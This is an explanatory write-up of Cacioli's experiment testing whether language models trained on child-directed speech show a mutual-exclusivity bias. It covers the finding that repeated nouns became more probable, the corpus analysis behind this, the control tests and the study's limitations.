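In the second passage, "ball" already names one of the objects. A model with something like mutual exclusivity should therefore assign "ball" a lower probability than in the first passage, and "cup" a higher one.

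All nine combinations of size and training time produced the opposite result. Naming the ball made "ball" more likely in 85 to 100 per cent of comparisons. On average, the repeated noun became roughly 1.8 to 4.4 times as probable, depending on the combination.

Cacioli could search the corpus for the reason. The nine test nouns reappear within the next three sentences 36 per cent of the time, as when a parent says "That's a ball. See the ball?" Only 524 of the 893,989 sentences contain two or more of the nouns, and most of those are phrases like "kitty cat". The models had learned that speakers repeat themselves, which explains the direction of the effect better than its size, because the nouns that parents repeated most did not produce the largest effects.

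A second test used invented words. In the pilot, the models had sometimes preferred an invented word to a familiar noun, which looked like exclusivity. But across the 45 models, the invented word was preferred on an average of 6.0 of eight items when the passage contained no familiar noun, and on only 2.7 when it did. Because the preference was stronger without the familiar object, it can't depend on that object already having a name. Cacioli attributes it to similarities between the invented words' internal representations. Many other studies could run the same kind of check by removing the part of a prompt that is supposed to cause an effect.

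The pilot also shows why a model must be able to do the task it is tested on. BabyBERTa had trained on sentences one at a time, so its predictions did not change with the preceding sentences. Cacioli left it out of the main experiment because this inability to use context would have looked like a lack of exclusivity.

The other models could use the earlier sentences, but their failure is still weak evidence about what a child could learn from speech. At the Denver average, a child hears about 6.5 million adult words by 17 months. The corpus contains fewer, although the models process 81 million words over 20 epochs. The main test also depends on understanding that "this" and "that" pick out different things, which is hard to learn from a transcript. Cacioli compared the models with what exclusivity predicts, not with people's answers to the same passages. The test has no counterpart to the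 adjectives Kouwenhoven and colleagues used to check CLIP.

Models that predicted speech better repeated themselves less, so a still better model might show exclusivity. Cacioli thinks this unlikely, because on the best-fitting curve the repetition would disappear only at a perplexity of 5.7, and the best models reached 15.2. But the curve accounts for less than half of the variation between models, and the 5.7 estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The experiment varied the size of the networks and the number of epochs, but not the amount of text.

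Success with an internet-scale model would have shown little about how toddlers acquire the assumption, because web text contains many passages that contrast one object with another, as well as descriptions of the "dax" experiment itself. If such a model had failed, the result would have been more informative than the child-scale model's failure, because a shortage of text could not explain it. Cacioli also could not have counted how often the nouns recur in a typical commercial model's training data, or retrained the model from other random starts.

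Giving the model images would have changed more than its size. Cacioli notes that every model reported to show mutual exclusivity had objects, pictures or symbols for words to refer to. In one of these studies, networks trained on spoken words and pictures showed it more strongly when they started with more visual knowledge, which may be another benefit of borrowed pretraining. A 2025 test found only a weak tendency toward mutual exclusivity in leading vision-language models, so images and enormous amounts of data don't guarantee it. Cacioli suggests that a learner may need things for words to refer to, but acknowledges that comparing separate studies can't establish this. Switching to a web-trained vision-language model wouldn't establish it either, because the images, the amount of text and the kind of text would all change.
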